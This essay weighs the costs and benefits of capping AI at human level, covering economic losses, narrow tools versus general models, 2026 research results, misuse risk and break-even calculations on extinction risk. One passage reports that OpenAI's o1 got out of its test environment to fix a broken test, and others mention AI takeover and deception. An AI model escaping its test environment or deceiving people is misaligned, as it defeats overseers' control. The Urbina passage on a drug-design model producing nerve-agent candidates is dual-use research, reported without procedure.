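Falling prices should help AI spread further. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects earlier estimates, which range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year.

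Prices would probably fall more slowly under a cap. The cost of achieving a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when AI first reaches that score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, and a cap would prevent new scores whose costs would fall at the faster rate. Even at the slower rate, a job that costs a dollar today would cost less than five cents in two years.

The savings from cheaper AI are limited, though, because finished work also requires retries, checks and a person's approval, as one reader of Roodman and Bye's post pointed out. If AI makes up 5% of the cost of a job, free AI would save only that 5%. Another reader suspected that AI companies are selling at a loss, in which case investors are funding part of the fall in prices, and that part could reverse.

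The larger gains probably need more capable models. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that lead its capability index, on its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, according to its *Our latest work*. Adoption alone won't enable such models to replace workers. But a cap at human level would still let developers fix many of these failings, because being a competent employee doesn't require superhuman ability.

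### How the yearly loss grows

If governments had frozen AI at its mid-2026 level, the share of tasks AI can affect in Korinek and colleagues' formula would stay at 14% and the gain on that work at 0.35, while adoption would continue at the middle scenario's pace. Without the freeze, the share and the gain would rise too. The table gives the extra output from AI for every $10,000 the economy produces.

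| Date | Suitable work done with AI | With the freeze | Without the freeze | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 10% | $29 | $29 | $0 |
| Mid-2027 | 16% | $46 | $64 | $18 |
| Mid-2028 | 24% | $69 | $129 | $60 |
| Mid-2029 | 34% | $100 | $243 | $143 |
| Start of 2030 | 40% | $118 | $323 | $205 |

The loss grows more than elevenfold between the first year and 2030. Better models add little while few people use them, but they add more as adoption grows. If adoption stayed at 10%, the loss in 2030 would be only $51.

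This supports the claim that a short cap holds back little at first, but it also means that each further year holds back more than the one before. The claim is weaker if better AI speeds up adoption. A company would need to reorganize much less for a system that could join it like a new employee than for a chatbot.

The pace of AI progress matters even more than adoption. By 2030, the same freeze would cost $22 per $10,000 in the modest scenario and roughly $1,200 in the extreme one. The GDP loss would be two to three times as large if investment responded as it does in the full model.

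Some assumptions make the loss look too large. The 14% figure mainly covers tasks for which people already use AI, and existing models could probably help with others. If they could affect 30% of tasks, the loss in the middle scenario would fall from $205 to $71. A cap at human level would also let models improve beyond their mid-2026 level. When the cap ended, businesses that had spent years learning to use AI could quickly switch to better models. They could not recover the output lost during the cap, but they might soon catch up with where they would have been without it.

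### Research outside medicine

A cap could delay better batteries, materials and crops, which could raise living standards for centuries. Korinek and colleagues find that little of this gain would come in the first few years. Even in their extreme scenario, AI raises the economy's stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, because research still depends on physical work and new ideas take decades to build up. If research spending stayed at that scenario's higher level, the stock would eventually be about 10% larger. They consider these figures a likely lower bound, since their model leaves out some of the ways research could speed up automation.

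Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also forecasts that physical research will advance less than digital research by the end of the decade. A cap would therefore first slow fields such as mathematics and software, where AI can work without a laboratory. It would affect energy and farming later, because people must build and test inventions in those fields before using them.

A cap would only delay most of these discoveries, but some harm done in the meantime would be permanent. For example, if cheap clean energy came ten years late, some species could die out during the delay.

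### What faster growth would do for poor people

About 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, the World Bank's line for extreme poverty. They have the most to gain from growth because an extra dollar matters most to them. The economists David Dollar, Tatjana Kleineberg and Aart Kraay studied 118 countries over four decades and found that the incomes of the poorest two fifths grew, on average, as fast as everyone else's. A poor family's income doubles in 23 years at 3% growth and in 12 years at 6%.

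But that finding is about growth within poor people's own countries, and AI could make the United States much richer without doing the same for Malawi. The gains could reach poor countries through cheaper goods, demand for their exports, foreign aid, and local use of AI for teaching or advice to farmers. AI could also replace the call-center and office work that some poor countries sell to rich ones.

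Even within a rich country, workers may see little of the increase. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, US GDP is 32% higher in 2030 than it would be without AI, but total labor income is only 0.5% higher. Wages rise by about a third in manual and other jobs that AI doesn't affect and fall by 11.5% in office and professional jobs. Almost all the extra income goes to owners of capital, and the world's poorest people own very little capital.

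Evidence from poor countries is limited and comes from older models. In Nigeria, a World Bank team tested an after-school program in which secondary students used a chatbot with a teacher's guidance. After six weeks, they scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than students outside the program, a large gain for so short a time. The comparison group received no extra lessons, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from AI.

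Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser through WhatsApp and found no clear average effect on revenue or profit. Businesses that had been doing well gained about 15%, while struggling ones did nearly 10% worse. The struggling owners had asked for help with harder problems. A more capable adviser might have served them better, so there is some reason to think a cap would deprive poor people of some benefits.

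Simple technology can also reduce poverty. The economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated that M-Pesa, a service for sending money by mobile phone, lifted 194,000 Kenyan households out of extreme poverty. A cap would leave people free to build similar services with existing AI. The best models that run on a consumer graphics card are at most about a year behind the leading ones, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Many of the poorest people still lack reliable electricity or a computer with such a card.

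Governments could do much more to reduce extreme poverty without waiting for AI. If people in extreme poverty fall short of the poverty line by an average of $1 a day, closing the gap would take about $290 billion a year, less than 1% of US GDP. Rich countries can already afford that and have chosen not to pay it. Superhuman AI would make helping cheaper, but they would still have to decide to help.

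### The cost of ending an investment boom

A cap could also hurt the economy immediately if companies stopped building data centers. One of Matthew Yglesias's readers worried that even a slowdown agreed between countries would burst an AI bubble and cause a slump.

Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replies that it is a mistake to subtract data-center construction from GDP and assume that nothing else would change. The resources now going into AI would go to other uses. Electricians could wire homes or factories, and investors could fund other businesses.

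In the long run, the people and money used for AI construction would move to other work, but moving them takes time. Suppose AI construction makes up 2% of GDP and stops overnight. If workers and suppliers need an average of six months to find other jobs and customers, GDP in the first year is 1% lower than it would have been, and then it recovers. The damage would be greater if falling share prices made people cut their spending or if lenders failed, and smaller if central banks lowered interest rates.

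A cap need not end the AI boom completely, because people would still want to use the models it allowed. Companies could switch their chips from training new models to running existing ones, which would make those models cheaper to use and help more businesses adopt them.

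## Whether narrow tools could deliver most of the benefits

A cap on general-purpose AI could leave developers free to improve narrow tools, such as systems that predict protein shapes or control the plasma in a fusion reactor. If those tools could produce most of the cures and inventions expected from superhuman AI, the benefits forgone under a cap would be much smaller than the earlier estimates. Several well-known researchers think narrow tools could do this. Critics reply that AI systems able to act for themselves will always do better, and that the hardest part of science is general thinking, which narrow tools can't do.

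### Four plans for keeping the benefits

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, rates AI systems on three properties. Autonomy is the ability to carry out long tasks without supervision, generality is the range of tasks a system can do, and intelligence is how well it matches human experts at whatever it does best. Aguirre thinks the worst dangers come from systems that are strong in all three, and the rules he proposes get stricter as a system combines more of them.

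| Strong in | Example | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | A simple chatbot | No requirements | No requirements |
| One | AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes | No requirements | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
| Two | MuZero, which teaches itself board and video games | Registration | A safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Human-level AI that works unsupervised | Government approval | Guaranteed limits on risk and a permanent off switch |
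| Any system above the computing limit | Superintelligence | Banned | Banned |

Aguirre's plan would limit training to 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit MIRI proposes. This would hardly affect narrow tools. AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of the computing that went into GPT-4, so even MIRI's limit would allow tools trained with thousands of times more computing than AlphaFold. But today's leading agents may already be strong in all three properties, in which case Aguirre's plan would also restrict some existing systems.

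Aguirre believes that humanity "may lose surprisingly little" by capping AI below superhuman level. He argues that we already have physicists and biologists, and that they need better tools. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of remarkable growth. But Aguirre admits that cures for all diseases would take longer, which he calls "a real cost".

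He also says that almost everyone would enjoy the benefits of superhuman AI if humanity waited until it was safe. That is roughly true for a five-year wait, during which about 310 million people would die. Over twenty years, more than 1.2 billion would die.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the same institute, makes a similar case in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He would allow every AI tool that meets national safety standards, much as regulators allow drugs and aircraft, and keep human-level general AI off the market until its developers could give quantitative guarantees that it is safe. He expects tools to reduce road deaths, improve medicine and education, and speed up work on clean energy. He thinks safe general AI will be worth the wait, even if it takes another couple of decades.

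Tegmark counts any AI as a tool if it stays under human control and helps people reach particular goals. By that definition even a superintelligence would be a tool if people could control it, so the claim that tools can do almost everything is little evidence that narrow ones can. According to Web Summit's *The 95% AI*, an AI-written summary of a talk he gave in 2025, he has since defined tools more precisely, as systems with one or two of the three properties.

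Yoshua Bengio would keep AI's generality and intelligence but give up its autonomy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. The system would have no goals of its own and no memory between questions.

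Such a system could still choose experiments, by looking for the one expected to reduce its uncertainty the most:

information gain = uncertainty about the theories now − expected uncertainty after the experiment

Suppose two theories of a disease are equally likely. In one experiment, the first theory gives a 90% chance of a positive result and the second a 10% chance. The expected gain is 0.53 bits, where one bit would settle the question. In another experiment, the chances are 60% and 40%, and the expected gain is only 0.03 bits, so the first experiment is about 18 times as informative. Scientists would run the first one, update the probabilities of the two theories, and use the formula again to choose the next experiment. The formula doesn't measure the value of studying the disease.

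Bengio and colleagues think that systems specialized in one field may be enough "for now", because most research stays within a single field. For research that crosses fields, they suggest using a general Scientist AI to train narrow systems, which would gain some of its problem-solving ability but know only their own subject.

Nobody has built a full Scientist AI yet. In July, Bengio's nonprofit LawZero set out the mathematical argument for its safety, described in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Training would never reward the system for the effects of its answers, so the system would have no incentive to manipulate anyone. The argument rests on stated assumptions and doesn't cover misuse, unintended errors or autonomous systems built on top of it. Later that month, LawZero received computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA to train and test the main components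 at scale.

A cap at human level would eventually stop Bengio's project too, because a general system that understood the world better than the best scientists would be superhuman even if it never acted. He is therefore offering an alternative to a cap, and one use he has in mind is helping people build superintelligence safely.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler would permit the most capability. He expects AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each doing a limited job such as translation, design or the development of new services. Together they could perform nearly every task at a superintelligent level without any single system having broad goals of its own.

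A human-level assistant that could call on hundreds of superhuman tools might outperform the best scientists in most fields. Aguirre would allow such combinations if people stayed in control of them. But the more of superhuman AI's benefits a combination delivered, the more it would resemble what the cap was meant to prevent. Drexler himself warns that people could use the services to build dangerous agents, and that the services might start to behave like an agent when they interact.

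Drexler wrote just before large language models changed how companies build AI. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that training a separate system for every task is wasteful. In its hypothetical example, automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a company that first spends $999 billion on one general model can adapt it to each task for $1 billion. For 100 tasks, the total falls from $100 trillion to about $1.1 trillion. Developers would keep most of that saving under a cap at human level, because they could still adapt the general models it allowed. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler granted that language models had surprised him but thought his basic picture still fit quite well.

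### Why agents might do better

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI tools will lose out to agents, meaning systems that take actions themselves. One reason is that people are slow. If people take up a share h of the time a job needs, and AI does the rest s times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ [h + (1 − h) ÷ s]

When people's work takes up half the time a task requires, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. A trading firm that keeps people in the loop will therefore lose to one that doesn't.

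In much of science, delays come mainly from waiting for cells, patients and machines. If a drug takes ten years to develop and people spend one of those years making decisions, replacing them with autonomous AI would save at most a year. Autonomy would matter much more in mathematics and software, where there is little to wait for besides human decisions.

A cap would also change competition, because if every company and country had to use tools, nobody would lose business by doing so. Branwen's economic argument is a good reason to expect people to break or resist such a rule, but it doesn't show how much benefit people would forgo by following it.

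His other reason, which does bear on the benefits, is that agents also learn better, because they can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiment to try next. Adapting an experiment as results come in can be 50% more efficient than fixing the design in advance. He adds that an agent should never do worse than a tool, because it can always decline to act.

That last step shows that agents are at least as good as tools, but not how much better they are. Bengio's design would capture part of the advantage by choosing experiments for people to run. The step also assumes that the freedom to act is harmless when unused, but supporters of a cap fear that freedom itself.

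It may be hard to keep tools from becoming agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, says that AIs tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. It cites OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Aguirre concedes that pushing any one of his three properties very hard tends to raise the others. This tendency toward agency is a serious problem for general models that are supposed to stay passive, but a much smaller one for a system like AlphaFold, which only predicts structures.

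A separate objection is that scientists are held up mostly by choosing good questions and connecting distant fields. Amodei had this in mind in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he wanted AI to do nearly everything a biologist does, not merely analyze data. For example, a narrow tool might not have shortened the 25 years that passed before anyone thought of editing genes with CRISPR.

Don Swanson, an information scientist, gave another example in 1986. Some papers reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily. Others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off circulation to the fingers, have unusually thick blood. The two groups of researchers hardly cited each other. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later found that it helped some patients.

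The connection was valuable, but finding it took wide reading more than extraordinary intelligence. A human-level model that had read both sets of papers might have made it. Swanson even built a simple program to search for similar gaps. His example supports the claim that science needs generality, but it is weak evidence that this generality must be superhuman.

### What AlphaFold and similar systems changed

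Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is the best case for narrow tools. Proteins are chains that fold into complicated shapes, and working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In a 2020 competition, AlphaFold predicted many proteins' shapes about as accurately as experiments could. DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and it counted over three million users by late 2025. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry.

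AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out through experiments over half a century. Few other fields have data that good, so AlphaFold's success may be hard to repeat.

People also had to decide what to use the predictions for, and then test them. Victoria Deneke and colleagues (2024) wanted to know how sperm attach to eggs, so they used AlphaFold to look for proteins that might join two sperm proteins already known to matter. They found a candidate called Tmem81, then showed that male fish and mice without this protein were infertile.

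Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with new experimental data and concluded that the predictions are "valuable hypotheses" that don't replace experiments. Around a tenth of AlphaFold's highest-confidence predictions had errors large enough to mislead a drug designer. Even perfect structures would have saved time at only one step of drug development. Five years after AlphaFold's code became public, regulators had not yet fully approved any AI-designed drug.

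AlphaGenome, which DeepMind introduced in 2025, takes up to a million letters of DNA and predicts how changing one of them would affect nearby genes. It matched or beat the best earlier models on 24 of 26 tests of such changes. It also reproduced how certain mutations found in leukemia patients switch on a cancer gene, a mechanism biologists already knew. Its predictions could help researchers work out which of the many mutations linked to a disease cause it. But the model has trouble when a gene's control switch lies far from the gene, and DeepMind didn't design it to predict an individual's health. It is too new for anyone to know how many treatments it will lead to.

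Materials science shows the risk of counting predictions as discoveries. In 2023, DeepMind's GNoME system proposed 2.2 million new crystals and judged about 380,000 of them stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of them. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample and found little evidence that the proposed compounds were new, credible and useful all at once. Also in 2023, a robotic laboratory in California reported making 41 new materials in 17 days. Josh Leeman and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed its data and argued that it had discovered no new materials, because the software had misread many of the results.

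Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used AI to narrow 32 million candidate battery materials to 18. Chemists made one of the 18, which could use up to 70% less lithium than existing materials, and ran a test battery with it. The search took days, but turning the material into a product that a factory can make cheaply will take much longer, and the search tool can't do that work.

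### What general models did in 2026

In October 2026, general models produced results in mathematics that no narrow tool had come close to matching. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 conjecture about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settled two other famous problems in every dimension. Human mathematicians had solved one of them in three dimensions only the year before.

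OpenAI also proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used it for decades without knowing whether it made mathematical sense. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), the committee that accepted the proof, said that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier human work the proof depends on. A related question, the mass gap, remained open.

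The third result refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which most computer scientists believed. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, must grow exponentially with the puzzle's size. An AI from OpenAI found a faster method, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic reported that one of its models had found the central idea of another refutation without human input.

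Physics calculations have become almost routine for AI. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished problems, each of which would typically take a world expert up to a day. It got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3. The researchers had at first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in their own solutions.

These results greatly weaken the idea that narrow tools will always be better at hard technical work. In 2024, AlphaProof, DeepMind's specialized system for proofs, helped solve four of the six problems at a competition for high-school students. Two years later, general models were solving problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. A cap at human level would rule out these models, unless regulators allowed versions that could do only mathematics.

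But people had posed every one of these problems, so the results are evidence of how well AI solves problems and little evidence of how well it chooses them. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well. A computer can check a proof, so a model can try many ideas and discard the failures without a laboratory. In biology, each failed attempt can take months.

The evidence from biology is thinner. In 2025, Google asked its AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on a general model, how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacteria. Within two days, its top suggestion matched an unpublished answer that José Penadés's team in London had reached after years of work. But the team had framed the question, and one of its earlier papers already contained part of the answer. The British research funder ARIA has begun testing systems that propose experiments and run them in automated laboratories. It wrote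 in June that people were only starting to see early results.

### Specialists and generalists on the same tasks

Researchers have made few direct comparisons between narrow tools and general systems. *AI for Biologists* (2026), a review of biological AI models, finds that independent tests concentrate on a few areas, mainly proteins and single cells. It also expresses doubt that scaling up a single general model will work for biology as it has for language.

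The clearest case of a general model outperforming a specialized one comes from *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026). This very large science model was trained on the same biological data as Biology-Instruction, a specialized language model, but with the text rewritten to read more smoothly. It scored 78.14 on predicting how brightly proteins glow, compared with 2.57 for the specialist, and 72.70 on predicting what enzymes do, compared with 19.79. The general model was also much larger, so its breadth may not explain the difference. The specialist is also a poor stand-in for a purpose-built system like AlphaFold, because it was a language model.

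*BioTool* (2026) tested whether models could correctly query biological databases, and small models with extra training on the task beat the best general models from late 2025. Claude 4.5 Sonnet led the general models with 81.4, and GPT-5.1 scored 55.4. GPT-5.1's weakness was almost entirely in one family of databases, where it scored 15.5. The small models had been trained on thousands of similar questions, whereas the general models were given only examples and instructions. A general model with the same training might have matched them.

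*The limits of bio-molecular modeling with large language models* (2026) compared 13 models on 26 tasks and found that none was best at everything. DeepSeek-V3.1, a large general model, did well across the tasks. NatureLM, a model built for science, scored below average. A fairly small general model ranked first on two tasks that involved predicting how molecules interact.

Specialized data seem to matter as much as the type of model. In *TheBioCollection* (2026), researchers trained two copies of the same general model and gave only one a large collection of biological data. That copy's average score on biology rose from 0.385 to 0.499, and it lost almost none of its general ability. This favors a cap at human level over a ban on general models, because under a cap developers could keep adding knowledge to the general models they were allowed to build.

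General models already do well on textbook biology. In *BioEVAL* (2026), the best ones correctly answered up to 90% of 359 PhD-level multiple-choice questions. But passing an exam is very different from finding a drug target, and the paper did not test specialist models on the same questions.

Connecting specialist models to language models has proved harder than it sounds. Some developers feed the output of a biology model into a language model that does the reasoning. *AI for Biologists* reports that two of these systems, BioReason and BioReason-Pro, stayed just as accurate when researchers scrambled their biological input, so the language models were apparently not using it. The usual tests also don't check whether an agent picks the right specialist model for a job, so nobody knows how well a human-level assistant with superhuman tools would work.

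### Which benefits narrow tools could supply

The answer differs a great deal from one benefit to another.

| Benefit | What narrow tools can contribute | What else it needs | Would narrow tools be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug targets | Link genes to diseases, predict protein shapes | Evidence from many fields about what causes a disease | Partly |
| Trial design | Choose patients, predict side effects | Regulators' approval and time to watch patients | Mostly |
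| Materials | Search millions of candidates | Synthesis, testing and cheap manufacture | Mostly, for a known purpose |
| Energy | Find battery materials, control fusion plasma | Construction, permits and investment | Mostly |
| Economic growth | Automate particular tasks | General systems that can take over whole jobs | No, though human-level AI might be |
| Ageing | Estimate biological age, screen drugs | An understanding of how many processes interact | Probably not |

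Genetics is the most promising route to finding drug targets. Eric Minikel and colleagues (2024) found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed in trials if genetic evidence linked their target to the disease. AlphaGenome and its successors could supply more of that evidence. But many diseases depend on diet, infection and age as well as genes, and someone has to combine the evidence on all of these. Trials of AI-designed drugs also suggest that narrow tools have so far improved the design of molecules more than the choice of targets.

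Clinical trials look easier to improve with narrow tools. Ruishan Liu and colleagues (2021) used data on about 61,000 lung-cancer patients to test trial eligibility rules. Many of the rules did little to protect patients, and relaxing them would have more than doubled the number of eligible patients. Changing such rules could shorten recruitment without superhuman AI.

In energy, the scientific work is often a small part of the job. DeepMind and Swiss physicists showed in 2022 that a narrow AI system could shape the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor, acting on its own thousands of times a second. A country that wants fusion power will still have to build the plants. Even solar projects, which need no further discoveries, often wait years for a connection to the grid.

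Narrow tools fall short most clearly on economic growth. Models of explosive growth require AI to replace workers across the economy, but a collection of separate tools couldn't do that because people would still have to do the work the tools didn't cover.

Ageing matters most, since the case for hurrying depends largely on ending it. Narrow tools have made some progress. In 2013, Steve Horvath built a simple statistical model that estimates a person's age from chemical marks at 353 places in the DNA, usually to within about four years. The model can't show whether a drug that changes the marks also makes people live longer. Ageing involves damage to cells, tissues and the immune system, each of which affects the others. Biologists don't agree on which causes come first, and no AI of any kind has solved the problem. Solving it seems to require general reasoning, though it is less clear that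 it requires superhuman reasoning.

If this is right, narrow tools could deliver many of the benefits but would be least able to deliver the one that accounts for most of the extra years of life in Bostrom's model.

How much narrow tools reduce the losses from a cap also depends on how fast they work. Suppose they would find a treatment d years later than superhuman AI would without a cap. If the cap delays superhuman AI by C years, patients get the treatment from whichever finds it first, so their extra wait is the smaller of d and C. For example, narrow tools that need three extra years would not shorten the delay from a one-year cap.

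The next table continues the earlier example, in which superhuman AI could prevent 37.2 million deaths a year and its launch is certain to go well. Narrow tools find half the treatments three years late and never find the rest, including those for ageing.

| Length of cap | Deaths if tools find nothing | Deaths if tools find half | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 37 million | 37 million | None |
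| 5 years | 186 million | 149 million | 20% |
| 20 years | 744 million | 428 million | 43% |

Aguirre and Tegmark's argument therefore supports a long cap better than a short one. Even under a long cap, narrow tools could recover at most half of the forgone benefits in this example.

### Tools that could help to kill

Narrow tools also carry risks, particularly in biology and chemistry. Fabio Urbina and colleagues (2022) worked at a small company that used AI to design drugs while avoiding toxic molecules. For a security conference, they changed the scoring to favor toxicity. In less than six hours, the system proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and others predicted to be deadlier. The researchers made none of them, and making them would have been the hard part for an attacker.

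Biology may be more worrying because diseases can spread. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used protein-design tools to rewrite known toxins, and found that many of the new versions got past the software that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. They then worked with suppliers to improve the software, and the improved software caught most of the rewritten toxins.

Aguirre accepts that an expert AI system for virology should face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he says developers would also have to restrict which powerful tools they released to the public, since users can usually remove the safety measures. Such rules would slow some vaccine research as well as some attacks. Exempting every narrow tool from the cap would deny patients fewer benefits, but it would put everyone at greater risk.

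The danger also affects how long it makes sense to wait. In Binder's model, with a 50% starting risk and 10% safety progress a year, the wait that was best for future generations was 38 years if other dangers carried a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction. If narrow biology tools doubled that yearly risk, the best wait would fall to about 31 years.

### An experiment to measure the share

A funder could measure how much narrow tools contribute by randomly assigning research projects to four groups. The first would use no AI, and the second would use only narrow tools. The third would add general models held to about human level, as a cap might allow, and the fourth would have the best general models available. Each team would look for a way to treat a disease. An independent laboratory would test each proposal on human tissue without knowing which group it came from, and the most promising proposals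 would go on to trials in patients.

The share of the benefit that narrow tools supply would then be

(success with narrow tools − success without AI) ÷ (success with the best general models − success without AI)

If the success rates were 10% without AI, 16% with narrow tools and 22% with the best general models, narrow tools would deliver half of the improvement that the general models do. Reliably detecting the difference between 16% and 22% would take about 670 projects in each group. That would be expensive, but the cost would be small compared with what the world spends on medical research.

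Half of the teams in each group should receive a question, and the other half should choose their own. If general models helped much more when teams chose their own questions, that would support the claim that choosing questions is the bottleneck. Comparing the last two groups would show how much benefit capping AI at human level would lose.

The experiment couldn't include superhuman AI, so today's best models would have to stand in for it. Funders could repeat the experiment with each new generation of models. If narrow tools delivered a shrinking share of the benefits, a cap would be holding back more each year. If their share stayed high, patients would lose much less by waiting, at least until researchers had exhausted what the tools could find.

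## How much risk a cap must remove to repay its delay

A cap saves more lives than are lost to the delay only if the probability of catastrophe falls far enough while people wait. We can calculate how large that fall must be and compare it with the fall researchers expect from a few years of delay.

### The break-even test

Consider someone alive today who wants to live to see a launch that goes well. If the launch happens now, the chance of that is 1 − p₀, where p₀ is the chance that the launch kills everyone. If a cap delays the launch by D years, the person has to survive the wait as well as the launch. Let m be the yearly death rate and p₁ the risk that remains when the cap ends. The delay repays itself if

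(1 − p₁) × e^(−mD) > 1 − p₀

The test ignores the years that people live while they wait. This is reasonable if a successful launch brings a very long life. Five years is less than half a percent of the 1,400 years in Bostrom's model. Binder makes a similar simplification in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* by treating a good outcome as so valuable that nothing before it affects the decision.

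At the actual death rate of about 0.75% a year, 3.7% of people would die during a five-year cap. To make up for the delay, the cap must reduce a 20% risk to below 16.9%, or a 10% risk to below 6.6%. Even eliminating a 2% risk wouldn't make up for the delay, because more people would die during the cap than the launch would be expected to kill.

The first two cases need similar reductions, of 3.1 and 3.4 percentage points. But safety has to improve by only 3.3% a year if the risk starts at 20%, against 8% if it starts at 10% and 23% if it starts at 5%. A cap is therefore much harder to justify to someone who already thinks the launch is fairly safe.

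Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% would make the test far stricter. To make up for five years of delay, a cap would have to cut a 20% risk to below 9.3%, and even eliminating a 10% risk would not be enough. Carlsmith also thinks 2.5% is too high, and uses 0.75%.

### If the prize is only 20 extra years

Suppose instead that superhuman AI adds 20 years to the 40 that the average person has left. The years lived while waiting now matter. Launching immediately gives people (1 − p₀) × 60 years on average. With a five-year cap and a death rate of 0.75%, the average is

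4.9 + 0.963 × (1 − p₁) × 56.4

People live an average of 4.9 years during the cap. Those who survive it have 36.4 ordinary years left, and a successful launch adds 20 more.

| Risk of launching now | Very long life, 0.75% death rate | Very long life, 2.5% death rate | 20 extra years, 0.75% death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27.3% | 20.7% | 31.8% |
| 20% | 16.9% | 9.3% | 20.7% |
| 10% | 6.6% | Cannot repay | 9.7% |
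| 5% | 1.4% | Cannot repay | 4.2% |
| 2% | Cannot repay | Cannot repay | 0.9% |

(The last three columns give the level that the risk must fall below during a five-year cap.)

With the smaller prize of 20 extra years of life, a five-year cap saves more years than it loses when the risk is 20%, even if safety research achieves nothing. Launching now has a 20% chance of taking away the five years that people would have lived under the cap, an average loss of about one year per person. The cap causes 3.7% of people to miss an 80% chance of 20 extra years, an average loss of 0.6 years per person.

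Even if AI would give people very long lives, m should count only the deaths it could prevent. If AI could prevent 60% of deaths, as in the earlier examples, m would be 0.45%, and a 20% risk would need to fall only to 18.2%.

How much risk people think a cap must remove to justify its delay also depends on their values. Grace (2025), in *Winning the power to lose*, argues that people who want to speed AI up and people who want to slow it down mostly want the same future and disagree about the facts. Several readers replied with the smallest reduction in risk that would justify a year's delay, and their answers differed enormously.

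Logan Riggs reasoned that about 1% of people die each year, so a year's delay is worthwhile only if it removes at least one percentage point of risk. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, put his threshold at 0.1 points, partly because a war or pandemic during the delay could leave the world less able to manage AI. If deaths were the only harm from waiting, he would accept a year's delay to remove 0.002 points. Oliver Habryka guessed that society would require a reduction of about 0.01 points.

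Barnett thought most people's values were closer to one point, noting that societies spend far more on healthcare than on preventing extinction. Greenblatt answered that they spend even less on ending ageing, and Barnett replied that much of ordinary medicine treats the diseases of old age. Spending is weak evidence because people may neglect a danger they don't yet believe in.

### What a few years might buy

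Amodei claims that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk because researchers can learn a lot from current models. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying them to prevent later dangers was like learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models can do these things, so researchers can observe what goes wrong and test remedies.

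This is a good reason to expect more from a year of research now than in 2023. It doesn't show how much risk the research would remove, and Amodei gives no figure. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei doesn't really argue for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland forecasts that reaching a very small risk would take many years, even with AI speeding up the safety research.

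Amodei and Lifland could both be right about what more time would achieve. A two-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers a 20% risk to below 18.8%. If two years of work cut the risk to 10%, the delay would be well worth it, but the remaining risk would still be far from very small.

A cap that passes the test can still be the wrong length. Suppose the risk falls from 20% to 10% in two years and then only to 9% by the fifth year. A person alive today has an 80% chance of living to see a successful launch if it happens now, 89% if it happens after two years and 88% after five. The five-year cap is better than launching now, but its last three years lower the person's chance by one percentage point. Bostrom's formula for the best delay avoids this mistake by weighing each further year separately.

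Barnett and Greenblatt disagreed most sharply about how much a delay would reduce the risk. Barnett doubted that even a long, well-timed one would reduce it by more than a tiny amount, because a pause would interrupt the feedback that comes from deploying AI.

Greenblatt proposed something close to a cap at human level. He would stop gains in general capability around the point where AI can do all safety research, while businesses kept finding uses for existing systems. He thought that two years of this would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a half, or perhaps a third, and that five years could plausibly halve it.

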